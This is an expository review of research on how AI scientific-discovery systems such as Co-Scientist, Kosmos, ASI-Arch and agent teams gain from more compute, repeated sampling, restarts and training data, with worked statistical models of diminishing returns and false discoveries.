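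Model judges do better at ranking whole systems, because errors on single hypotheses partly cancel out. In *Before the Action* (2026), experts and a judge model each decided the same 1,500 comparisons, and the rankings based on their decisions ordered about 95% of system pairs the same way. In biomedicine, Co-Scientist's main field, the figure was about 77%.

A tournament can also include a fixed reference point. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) enters the abstract of a published paper and tracks how far the machine's hypotheses are above or below it. A model still picks the winners, but any gain is at least relative to a text that does not change during the run.

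*Ideation Arena* (2026) computes Elo ratings from the choices of human experts. In one workflow it tested, a model drafts several research directions, selects one and develops it into a proposal. This workflow was rated 177 points higher than the same model working alone, which corresponds to winning about 73% of matches between the two. So some extra computation can produce ideas that experts prefer. However, the comparison has only two levels of computation, so it cannot show whether a further increase would help as much.

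### Kosmos and the value of later cycles

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, starts with a dataset as well as a question. A run can last up to 20 cycles and 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, agents do up to ten tasks, each either analysing the data with code or searching the literature. They add their results to a structured record, which the program uses to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, and ends with three or four written reports.

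Seven academic groups evaluated the results of such runs at cycles 5, 10 and 20. They reported that the number of valuable findings rose linearly with the number of cycles, which would mean constant marginal returns. They estimated that making the findings from 20 cycles themselves would have taken an average of 6.1 months, roughly double the estimate for five cycles.

The first five cycles were worth about three months of working time, or 0.6 months each, and the next fifteen added another three, or 0.2 months each. Four times as many cycles therefore produced about twice the value, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.5.

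Both results could be right if the later findings were as numerous as the earlier ones but less substantial. Value may also have risen in a straight line that did not start at zero. The line 2 + 0.2x, where x is the number of cycles, gives 3, 4 and 6 months at the three checkpoints, while a square-root curve gives 3, 4.2 and 6. The groups' estimates for cycle 20 had a standard deviation of 2.5 months, which is far too large to distinguish the line from the curve. At 80 cycles the line would give 18 months and the curve 12, but the tests stopped at 20.

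Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate by counting the work done. They allowed 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis, which came to 4.1 months per run. This figure measures effort, so it would rise by about half if the program read twice as many papers, even if all the extra ones were irrelevant.

Scientists also checked 102 statements from three of the reports, without seeing the code or papers behind them, and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two. The percentages imply that only 19 statements were of this last kind, 11 of them accurate, so the 57.9% is imprecise. It is still the most relevant figure here, because a theory has to connect separate findings.

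In one run, Kosmos's explanation went further than its data allowed. Kosmos analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and correctly found that the cells seemed to be recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then ruled out the rival explanation that the cells were making new ones. The data gave the amounts at only a single moment, and deciding between the two explanations would have required measurements over time, so more cycles on the same dataset could not have settled the question.

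### Changing only the budget

Researchers measured Co-Scientist and Kosmos as their runs progressed, so the amount of computation changed along with everything else that happens during a run. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues ran a controlled test by giving IdeaScientist the same problems with different computation budgets. One of its agents looks for a gap in existing methods, a second looks for a mechanism from another field that could fill it, and a third writes a proposal, which must include predictions and the observations that would refute them.

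In one study, researchers ran an AI system on 40 machine-learning problems with three different limits on the number of turns each agent could take. The average reward rose from 0.290 at the lowest limit to 0.465 at the highest. The reward combines a judge model's ratings with a comparison against a paper that human researchers later wrote on the same problem.

Much of this gain probably came from more runs producing a valid proposal. Only 60% did at the lowest limit, while all of them did at the highest. If the failed runs scored zero, the valid proposals at the lowest limit averaged 0.290/0.60, or 0.48, which is no worse than the average at the highest. A system with too little budget to finish will show large returns at first, but these are weak evidence of the returns once every run finishes.

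The experiment also shows why the budget has to be varied deliberately. Among runs with the same limits, those that used more turns or tokens did not score higher, probably because the program took more turns on harder problems. Someone who compared only those runs could wrongly conclude that computation had no effect.

### Teams and independent agents

Extra computation can also be used to run more agents. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked separately with teams of identical agents that shared a folder. Team members had no assigned roles. They posted results, failures and scores in the folder, and were instructed to try different approaches and to adopt another member's only when it was clearly better.

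In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. The table gives the share of attempts that solved a whole game, averaged over 25 games. A group of independent agents got credit if any one of them succeeded.

| Number of agents | Independent | Team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

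The gain came from a few games. The team of five solved only four of the 25, but single agents had failed to solve one of these in all 64 attempts, and the team solved it 65% of the time.

Whether these returns are diminishing depends on whether the input is measured in agents or tokens. Going from three agents to five multiplied the solve rate by 1.74, slightly more than the 1.67-fold increase in agents. But the number of tokens the agents wrote tripled, from about 8 million to 24 million, so the solve rate grew as roughly the 0.5 power of tokens. Two team sizes are too few to establish a curve.

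Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a problem takes m steps, and agent i needs time X_ij for step j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has done every step alone, which takes min_i Σ_j X_ij. A team that shares each step as soon as one member completes it needs only Σ_j min_i X_ij. For example, if one agent would take one hour for step one and five for step two, and another would take four and two, each would need six hours alone. Together they need three, because the first agent solves step one in an hour and the second then solves step two in two hours.

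The model also predicts that teams will not help if there is only one step, or if nobody can tell that a step has succeeded, because there is then nothing useful to pass on. Nor will they help if all the agents copy the same approach, because five of them then search no more widely than one. The model leaves out the time spent reading and writing messages, which matters when budgets are small. On the games, independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. When five team members split a single agent's budget, they did worse than that agent in both games tested.

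Teams also did better on two optimisation tasks. In the first task, agents wrote programs that pack irregular shapes into a rectangle. The best team of three scored 0.945 in three hours, against 0.883 for the best of 60 single runs. One agent came up with placing each piece where it touches the most others, a second made the idea work, and a third extended it to the edges of the rectangle. In the second task, agents shortened a program that recognises handwritten digits. A team of four got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human version.

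The advantage disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical computing tasks. Teams of two solved 60.7% of these, compared with 62.4% for two independent agents. In the packing and digit tasks, agents could get an exact score at any time, but on Terminal-Bench the official check ran only after they had finished, and earlier checks often covered only some of the requirements.

### Plateaus that a fresh start relieves

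Long runs tend to stall even when the scores are exact. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a single agent, four separate agents and a team of agents that communicated on tasks such as a programming contest and speeding up code for a simulated processor. On the contest, the separate agents improved their average best score by only 1.2% in the second half of the budget.

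The researchers suspected that the agents' own history was limiting their progress, since every new attempt started from a growing record of earlier ones. They took runs that had stalled on the contest problem and continued them for 30 more attempts per agent. Some runs kept their full history, while the others restarted with only the best program found so far.

| | Gain with history | Cost | Gain after restart | Cost |
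|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | $6.66 | 4.5% | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | $27.51 | 7.0% | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | $24.67 | 9.2% | $15.32 |

Restarting used less computation because the model processed less text at each turn. The averages come from only three repetitions, and the team's gains varied widely, but restarting did better in all three setups.

The agents' records support the explanation. Before the first restart, team members' median change to the program fell from about 150 lines to 30, and the reasoning they wrote per attempt fell to about a quarter of its earlier length. Both rose again after a restart. On the processor task, 70% of the single agents' turns produced no new program, nearly always because the agent declared that no further progress was possible. One agent wrote that it had reached "the practical limit" at 1,710 processor cycles.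 It later got down to 1,644, and a team with restarts reached 1,077.

A flat curve can therefore reflect how a program manages its memory. Researchers should at least try a restart before concluding that more computation won't improve the results. Returns still diminish with restarts, though. On the contest problem, the gain was 11.2% after the first restart, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third.

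### From puzzles to theories

The experiments with the best controls are furthest from science.

| Experiment | What the system produced | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Scientific hypotheses, mostly biomedical | Its own model judges |
| Kosmos | Findings and explanations from scientific data | Estimates by academic groups |
| IdeaScientist | Proposals for machine-learning methods | A judge model, partly by comparison with a human paper |
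| Communicating teams | Game solutions, packing programs, a small classifier | Exact rules or measurements |
| Restarts | Programs for puzzles and optimisation | Exact measurements |

In these results, gains repeatedly depended on two conditions. The budget had to be large enough, since with a small one IdeaScientist often failed to finish and teams did worse than independent agents. Feedback also had to rank intermediate results correctly, so that the next round built on the better one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that, for reasoning in general, extra computation works best when it produces varied attempts and those attempts are evaluated reliably. Otherwise, it may only produce more redundant or incorrect reasoning.

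The returns also depend on the model's starting ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that extra computation helps most when a model is moderately good at the task. A weaker model repeats its failures and a stronger one has little left to gain, so no single exponent can describe the returns. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this account. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not solve most of the games, while the newer GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of them, so using a team could improve its results very little.

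The search for equations meets the condition on feedback better than other scientific problems do. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) measures computation by the number of equations the model proposes. It leaves out the computation used to check them, which is negligible compared with that used to run the model. Testing a hypothesis about a disease, by contrast, takes far more resources than generating it. Some of Co-Scientist's drug suggestions worked on cancer cells in the laboratory, but the tests took place after a run had ended and experts had chosen what to test, so the results could not guide the run.

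Restarts would also be riskier in such fields. In a packing problem, the best program contains most of what the earlier attempts achieved, so the agents can safely discard the rest. In science, a failed prediction is evidence against a theory, and a system that discarded that evidence might propose the same theory again. When restarting, a system would need to discard its old reasoning but keep its observations.

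*CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, uses real data earlier in the process. Model judges compare its hypotheses in pairs, with testability among the criteria, but the system uses the resulting Elo ratings only to choose which four to test in each round. It records each prediction before analysing the patient data, then reports the size, direction and uncertainty of the effect. It lists effects that go against the prediction separately, and does the same for predictions that the data cannot test. Counting the hypotheses that pass such a test at different budgets would measure returns much better than comparing their Elo ratings.

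## Do repeated attempts keep producing new theories?

The simplest way to use more computation is to ask a model the same question again. The model chooses tokens partly at random, so each run can produce a different theory. After enough runs, though, most answers repeat earlier ones, so the returns depend on how quickly new theories become rare.

### How soon ideas repeat

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had an agent write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as coding and factual accuracy. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity in meaning to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

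The figure of 200 depends on the threshold, since a higher one would have let more ideas count as distinct. A late idea has thousands of earlier ones it could match, so the share of new ideas would fall even if the agent kept generating ideas in the same way. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the agent got worse.

Ratings of single ideas do not reveal this repetition; detecting it requires measuring the whole collection. Reviewers in the same study rated the machine ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, against 4.8 for ideas by human experts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

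Jansen and colleagues measured this for Theorizer by submitting nine questions repeatedly and having a judge model decide, in more than 43,000 comparisons, whether two laws made the same claim. Soon, every new theory written from the model's memory was a duplicate, while theories based on retrieved papers repeated one another less. The two methods also produced partly different theories. Of the theories written from memory, 32% had no counterpart among 40 theories based on papers.

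Repetition changes which method is cheaper per new theory. A theory generated from the model's memory costs about $0.04 in model fees and one based on papers about $0.26, so $10.40 buys about 260 theories from memory or 40 based on papers. If the model runs out of new theories from memory after the first few dozen, the rest of the 260 add nothing.

Retrieved papers probably help because they vary the model's input. When the evidence is too long for the model, Theorizer leaves out a random part of it, so two runs on the same question can use different findings. Runs from memory have the same question as input every time. For accuracy-focused theories, the researchers also turned off random token sampling, so the same input produces nearly the same text. If the comparison included those theories, some of the repetition came from this setting rather than from a lack of ideas.

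Other experiments also suggest that the variety of ideas depends heavily on the input. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examines how fifteen models respond to open-ended prompts on twelve general topics. With the original wording, 48% of the responses that could be grouped by idea expressed the most common one. Two other wordings, one of which gave the model a poet's persona, reduced this to about 35%. In the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, ten hypotheses about the same materials paper contained only 3.6 distinct ideas, even when they came from ten models, compared with 6.5 for hypotheses about different papers.

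Bisht and colleagues also explain why adding critics does not solve the problem. A critic can reorder the hypotheses a model has already written, but it cannot make the model more likely to write unusual ones.

Developers can also prevent duplicates by letting each agent see what the others have proposed. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of 16 AI researchers, all running on GPT-6 Astra, that designs neural networks. Up to eight work in parallel, but they must make proposals one at a time so that they don't repeat one another. This avoids wasted experiments but adds some waiting. The rule also suggests that the developers still expected duplicates from one of the strongest models of 2026.

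Not every study finds a plateau, but returns can diminish severely without one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measures how closely a growing pool of machine-written product ideas approaches 200 human ones. The average distance from a human idea to the nearest machine idea was 0.546 with 100 machine ideas and 0.478 with 1,000, and the decline showed no sign of stopping. But that tenfold increase reduced the distance by only 12%. If each further tenfold increase reduced it by the same proportion, halving the original distance would take about 16 million ideas. For the human idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell even more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

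### The cost of the next discovery

In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard offer a mathematical explanation of why discoveries become more expensive. They model an AI system that repeats four steps:

1. *Generate.* The model writes a batch of candidates, such as proofs, molecules or hypotheses.
2. *Verify.* A verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. *Accumulate.* The system stores the accepted candidates.
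4. *Retrain.* Developers update the model using the stored results, which changes what it generates next.

Some valid results are much easier to find than others. We can model this by assuming that a single attempt finds the jth most likely result with probability c/j^α, where c is a constant. This is a Zipf distribution. If the list of results is endless, α must be above 1, because otherwise the probabilities would add up to infinity.

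After S attempts, the system has found the result at rank j an average of Sc/j^α times. If this number is well above 1, the system has almost certainly found the result, and if it is well below 1, it probably hasn't. The number equals 1 at rank (cS)^(1/α). The system has found nearly everything ahead of that rank and some results beyond it, and the number found beyond it is also proportional to (cS)^(1/α). The number of distinct discoveries, D, therefore grows as S^(1/α). This means the number of attempts needed grows as D^α, and so does the total cost if every attempt costs the same.

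If α = 1.5 and every attempt produces some valid result, c is about 0.38. The most likely result turns up in 38% of attempts, the tenth most likely in one of 83, the hundredth in one of 2,600, and the thousandth in one of 83,000. After 2,600 attempts, the system has made about 270 distinct discoveries, and about one attempt in 15 still finds something new. After 83,000 attempts, it has made about 2,700, and only one attempt in 46 finds something new. Making ten times as many discoveries takes about 32 times as many attempts, because 10^1.5 is about 31.6. If compute doubles every year, the total number of discoveries grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, each year.

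| α | Cost of ten times as many discoveries | Yearly growth in total discoveries if compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 times | 94% |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 78% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 59% |
| 2 | 100 times | 41% |

Nobody has measured α for a scientific field. Avestimehr and colleagues assign illustrative values to four kinds of mathematics: 2 for elementary mathematics, 1.5 for competition problems, 1.2 for research and 1.05 for open problems. The hardest kind can have the lowest value because α measures how strongly the probability is concentrated on a few easy results, not how hard a typical result is. In a field of open problems, the first discovery might take a million attempts and the tenth not many more.

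Similar counting problems arise in linguistics, where Heaps' law describes how the number of different words in a text grows with its length. *Alternative routes to universal diversity scaling in component systems* (2026) models such growth as a series of steps, each of which duplicates an existing item or adds a new one. In this model, the shape of the growth curve depends on how the chance of a new item changes as the collection grows.

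The levelling off that Si and colleagues observed is sharper than a power law predicts. With α = 1.5, an agent that had reached 200 distinct ideas after 4,000 attempts would have found about 35 of them in the last thousand, and the curve would still be visibly rising. A plateau suggests that the agent had nearly exhausted the ideas it could reach from its prompt, or that the similarity measure was too coarse to register finer differences. *NOVA* allows for such a plateau, because the power law applies to a finite list only while most of it remains undiscovered. The power law also requires that the share of candidates that are valid, and the share of valid candidates that the verifier accepts, do not fall towards zero. If either does, the number of attempts needed rises faster than D^α.

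Researchers can estimate the returns from further attempts before making them. *NOVA* restates two statistical formulas for this, which can also estimate how many animal species a survey has missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 attempts produce 55 distinct hypotheses, of which 30 appear once, 12 twice, 6 three times and 7 four times. The Good–Turing formula estimates the probability that the next attempt produces a new hypothesis as the number of hypotheses that appeared once divided by the number of attempts, here 30%. The Good–Toulmin formula predicts how many new hypotheses another 100 attempts would produce by alternately adding and subtracting the counts. This gives 30 − 12 + 6 − 7, or about 17 new hypotheses, compared with 55 from the first 100 attempts.

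Both formulas assume that the model and the prompt stay the same. They measure variety rather than discovery, because they count false hypotheses and ones the system already found in an earlier batch.

### False discoveries near the frontier

A verifier that is good enough early on can become useless later. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, 1% are valid and new, and the rest repeat known results. The verifier accepts 90% of the valid candidates and 1% of the invalid ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 candidates under these conditions, and again after the easy discoveries have run out and only 0.1% of candidates are valid and new.

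| | 1% valid and new | 0.1% valid and new |
|---|---|---|
| Valid new candidates | 1,000 | 100 |
| Accepted valid new candidates | 900 | 90 |
| Invalid candidates | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Accepted invalid candidates | 500 | 500 |
| False share of newly accepted results | 36% | 85% |

The verifier accepts as many invalid candidates as before, but they now outnumber the real discoveries by more than five to one. To keep false results to 10% of what it accepts, it could accept no more than 0.2% of invalid candidates in the first case and 0.02% in the second. As new results become rarer, this limit must fall in proportion, unless the model also writes fewer invalid candidates.

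Statistical tests fall far short of this. POPPER, the system that tests hypotheses against existing data, limits its false-positive rate to 10% and detected about 60% of the hypotheses its designers took to be true. As the verifier in the first case, it would accept about 5,000 false hypotheses and 600 true ones, so 89% of the new results would be false. A 10% limit is reasonable for a scientist with one hypothesis, but not for a program that submits 100,000. The limit can be set lower, but POPPER would then need more data to detect the same effects.

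CodeScientist, a program that runs its own computer experiments, accepts many discoveries that fail closer checks. Jansen and colleagues report that only 30% of its discoveries passed a human expert's examination, which included a code review and a replication. In mathematics, a proof checker can reduce false acceptances of formal proofs to practically zero. Repeated attempts are therefore much safer there, although someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

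### Retraining on accepted results

The fourth step in the loop can help discovery by teaching the model what has worked, but it can also harm discovery by making the model more likely to produce the same kind of result again. In the simplest version of *NOVA*, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of every stored result by a fixed factor and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, which makes anything not yet stored less likely.

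Suppose a model writes a particular undiscovered theory once in 10,000 attempts, and each round consists of 1,000 attempts. Without retraining, the theory would turn up about once every ten rounds. Now suppose retraining halves its probability after each round. The expected number of appearances is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. The chance that the system ever writes the theory is therefore at most about 18%, however many rounds it runs. Avestimehr and colleagues use the term *lock-in* for this effect, in which early successes crowd out ideas that the original model could have reached.

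The proposed remedy is *anchoring*, or pulling the model back towards a fixed starting point in every round, for instance by mixing the original training data into the new. This limits how far any probability can drift. If anchoring keeps the theory's probability within a factor of ten of the original, the theory turns up at least once every 100 rounds on average, so the system will eventually find it. Anchoring also preserves the D^α law if the original model's probabilities followed a Zipf distribution.

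Anchoring can't make a model produce something that the original model had no realistic chance of producing. It also doesn't remove false results from the store. Retraining on a false result makes the model more likely to generate it again, so a single mistake by the verifier can cause the same false result to recur many times.

The retraining equations are a simplification, and Avestimehr and colleagues don't claim that real neural networks follow them exactly. Bisht and colleagues describe a slower version of the same loop, in which AI-assisted papers become part of the text used to train later models. They cite Shumailov and colleagues, who found that successive generations of models trained on machine-written text lose rare outputs first. They also cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others,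 but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrowing in the range of topics studied.

### When the distribution changes

The law for the expected number of attempts assumes that the ranking of possible discoveries stays roughly the same. A better model can change that ranking. A theory at rank 1,000 for an old model might be at rank 10 for its successor, which in the example with α = 1.5 would cut the expected number of attempts from 83,000 to 83. Researchers therefore cannot use an exponent fitted to one model to predict what the next one will discover.

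Switching to another model of equal ability can also help if it tends to produce different theories. In the same example, the first 2,600 attempts produced about 270 discoveries. Another 2,600 with the same model would add about 160, while a second model whose easy discoveries were entirely different would add about 270. The hypotheses that Bisht and colleagues collected suggest that current models' ideas overlap heavily, so the gain from switching would probably be much closer to 160.

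A new instrument goes further because it adds results that were previously out of reach. No number of attempts to explain old telescope images would reveal what a planet's atmosphere absorbs at wavelengths nobody had measured. *NOVA* treats discoveries as items on a list and acknowledges that it leaves out new measurements and new ways of framing a problem.

People can also steer the search. *NOVA* splits the human contribution into three factors that multiply: guiding the model towards promising areas, checking its results and adding new ideas. Guidance is especially valuable when new results are rare. If an expert's hint raises the share of valid new candidates from 0.1% to 1%, the system makes ten times as many discoveries from the same number of attempts. The false share in the table also falls from 85% to 36%, even if the verifier doesn't improve.

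*Priced Guidance* (2026) proposes measuring the value of such hints by how many bits of extra information a model needs to arrive at a particular research idea. In information theory, an outcome with a probability of one in 2^b takes b bits to specify, so a hint worth ten bits would replace about a thousand blind attempts, and one worth twenty bits about a million. If a scientist can supply those twenty bits in a sentence, asking the scientist is likely to be more efficient than running the attempts.

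### Why some discovery curves look straight

Two studies that counted discoveries over long runs seem to contradict each other. Rovai's *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* reports a flattening curve, while a 2025 study of neural-network designs, which Rovai cites under Liu's name, reports a straight line.

Rovai's programs propose equations in arithmetic, logic or list processing, check them by substituting values, and keep the ones that hold. Two effects control how fast the collection grows. A larger collection supplies more parts for building new equations. But each stored equation also makes a small fraction μ of the possible candidates redundant, so with N equations in store, the chance that a candidate is still new is (1 − μ)^N, or about e^(−μN). Together these give the growth rate

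dN/dt = K N^k e^(−μN),

where t is running time and K and k are constants. While N is far below 1/μ, the last factor is close to 1 and, for k below 1, the collection grows as a power law. Beyond 1/μ, growth slows sharply. Strictly, it never stops under this equation. Each doubling of the running time eventually adds about the same number of equations. The simpler curve that Rovai fitted to the data does have a ceiling.

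The saturating curve matched all five complete runs of 500 rounds better than a power law did. But when Rovai fitted both curves to the first 100 rounds and used them to forecast the other 400, the power law had the smaller error in all five runs. The runs ended with 912 to 1,210 equations, and the estimated turning points were between 909 and 1,667, so the data contained little or no saturation. The saturating curve probably matched the complete runs better because it is more flexible.

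Rovai also compared the two curves on two libraries of computer-checked mathematics and again got opposite results. For mathlib4, the saturating curve forecast the number of new files about seven times more accurately than the power law. For the Mathematical Components library, the power law forecast the number of changes about 67 times more accurately. These libraries are weak evidence about compute, because people write most of the material and Rovai measured growth over months. Mathlib4 also grew abruptly when its contributors moved it from an older version of the software, so its later slowdown may partly reflect the end of that move.

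*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that designs variants of DeltaNet, a type of neural network that processes long texts with little compute. A language model proposes a design and writes the code, then the system trains a small version and records the result. In 1,773 such experiments, 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers selected about 150 of them for testing at a larger size, and 105 passed. The cumulative number of these successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, with what Xu and colleagues call "no saturation in sight".

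The line is straight partly because the standard for success never changed. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes the same kind of search, also defines the 105 as designs that surpassed DeltaNet. Once the system had a good design, it could modify it and often surpass DeltaNet again. Among the successful designs found after the first 900 experiments, about 78% descended directly from designs found before then. ASI-Arch filters out superficial variants by comparing each proposal with the five most similar earlier ones, but this kind of filter still admits many modest modifications. The successful designs relied mostly on a few familiar components, and only 6.6% of their ideas came from the model itself instead of the literature or earlier experiments.

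The curve would have looked very different if a design had to beat every earlier one to count. If the designs had come in random order of quality, the expected number of record-breakers in 1,773 experiments would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,773, or about eight. ASI-Arch learned from its results, so it would probably have set more records than that, but far fewer than 105. The quality of the pool did keep improving. Xu and colleagues found that prediction errors continued to fall after the system's combined score began to flatten at around 900 experiments. They attribute the flattening to the score's formula, which compresses large gains.

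Of the 1,350 designs that passed the first test, the researchers chose 150 to test again at large scale. The final count of 105 successes therefore also depended on how many designs they chose and how they spread those choices over the run. More large-scale tests would almost certainly have produced more successes from the same experiments.

Even if we accept the count, a straight-line trend over this range could still level off later. Suppose the true curve starts at 6.5 successes per 100 experiments and has a ceiling of 1,000 designs, following y = 0.065x/(1 + 0.065x/1,000). The table compares this curve with a straight line that meets it at 1,773 experiments.

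| Experiments | Straight line | Curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 887 | 52 | 55 |
| 1,773 | 103 | 103 |
| 17,730 | 1,033 | 535 |
| 177,300 | 10,330 | 920 |

Halfway through the run, the two differ by only three designs, which is well within the random variation of that count. A power law with α = 1.05 would be just as hard to distinguish from either. The difference becomes obvious only with ten times as many experiments, and nobody has run that many.

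Xu and colleagues repeated the search twice with a newer language model, but each repetition stopped at 120 results. They also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolutionary search, using the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced usable designs in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. Changing the program around the language model can therefore make usable designs accumulate much faster early on, but these runs are too short to show when the rate begins to fall.

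Later research also raises the standard for a discovery. Xu and colleagues trained their five leading designs at a still larger size, and their average accuracy was 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet's. The weakest of the five scored 51.11%, below the 51.38% of Mamba2, a design published in 2024. The team of 16 AI researchers built on GPT-6 Astra works on the same problem but has to beat GDN2, a baseline from 2026. Some of the 105 designs might not count as discoveries by that standard.

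## What does more data add?

An AI system can get more data in three ways. Developers can train the model on more text, the system can retrieve more papers while it works, or someone can make new measurements. Extra training text can affect all of a model's answers, but text that repeats what the model has already learned adds little. Retrieved papers affect only the question at hand, and once the system has the relevant ones, retrieving more mostly gives it more to read. Training text and papers both record what people have already observed. A new measurement can contradict a theory that fits all earlier observations, so its value depends on which theories haven't yet been ruled out.

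### Facts that appear once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) connects a model's discoveries to *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If each document states one fact, the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. The Good–Turing formula uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next document will state a new fact. If 1,000 documents contain 300 monofacts, that chance is about 30%. A high monofact rate is therefore a sign that the collection is far from complete.

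In 2024, Kalai and Vempala proved that the monofact rate also sets an approximate minimum for how often a calibrated model makes false statements. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often those statements occur. In the example, such a model would produce statements absent from its training data about 30% of the time. They assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 30% would be false. These assumptions are reasonable for facts like the year a novel came out, which nobody can work out from other facts, but they also imply that a model would almost never discover anything.

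Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that science is different because existing knowledge makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others. They call the plausible ones the *frontier*. The frontier contains both true and false statements, and the training data are not enough to tell which are which. If a share γ of the frontier statements that a model writes is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood when γ is 0.5 and nine when γ is 0.9, but statements that likely to be true are usually small steps. A model that makes bolder guesses, with γ at 0.1, writes nine falsehoods for every discovery.

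The real ratio is worse, because some unseen statements fall outside the frontier and are almost certainly false. Suppose 30% of a model's statements are unseen, a third of those fall outside the frontier, and half of the remaining unseen statements are true. Then 10% of all its statements are discoveries and 20% are false.

As a collection from one source grows, more of its facts appear more than once, and the monofact rate falls. If the facts follow a Zipf distribution with α = 1.5, ten times as many documents cut the rate by more than half. The theory therefore predicts that a calibrated model trained on the larger collection would state fewer new truths, partly because more truths would already be in its training data. Text from an unfamiliar source, full of facts that appear nowhere else, would raise the rate again.

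### Monofacts in materials science and genomics

To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues further trained two open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The materials examples came from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. A model received a set of chemical elements, some required properties and a crystal structure with unlabelled atoms, and had to give the exact chemical formula. The test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version of the database. Here a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred in only one training example. The researchers varied the share of monofacts but kept the number of examples fixed, at 10,000 in the first stage of training and 4,000 in the second, which added written reasoning.

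The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

| | No monofacts | Half monofacts | All monofacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal structure | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without it | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Monofacts helped, but the model already found 21.3% of the formulas when the extra training contained none. It had been trained on a huge amount of text before the experiment, and nobody knows the monofact rate of that text. Going from no monofacts to half added about one percentage point, which could be chance, and going from half to all added more than five.

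In the genomics task, a model was given a 200-base stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would change gene activity by given amounts in three types of human cell. A sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other training example. The first stage used 20,000 examples and the second 4,000. Discoveries again rose with the monofact rate, for both models and after both stages.

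A training set with a high monofact rate is usually more varied, and that variety could have explained the gains. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore built training sets that each had 10,000 materials examples covering 5,000 element combinations, and varied only how many combinations appeared once. The model still made more discoveries when more combinations appeared once. Letting it reason for longer increased discoveries at every monofact rate but did not remove the advantage of a higher rate.

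After three or five passes through the same second-stage data, however, the discovery rate was roughly flat across monofact rates. The extra passes helped when monofacts were rare, but a single pass worked best when they were common. Repetition also made the model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy, especially when monofacts were common. Developers who lack rare facts therefore can't compensate by training on the same ones again.

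The predicted link between discoveries and falsehoods held only in part. On unused examples from the 2024 database, both rose with the monofact rate. On the newer materials, 98% to 99% of the model's answers were formulas it had not seen in this training, whatever the monofact rate, and with more monofacts, more of the answers were true and fewer were false. The number of falsehoods that accompany each discovery is therefore not fixed, at least when the test differs from the training data.

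In all these figures, a discovery counts only when the model gives the exact answer on record. A different formula with all the required properties scores zero, and so does a different DNA edit with the same effect. The materials task also gives the model the crystal structure of the material it has to find, a hint that a real search would lack. Without the structure, the model found fewer formulas, but monofacts added about as much. Because the size of the training sets never changed, the experiments show which data help, but not what a larger amount would add.

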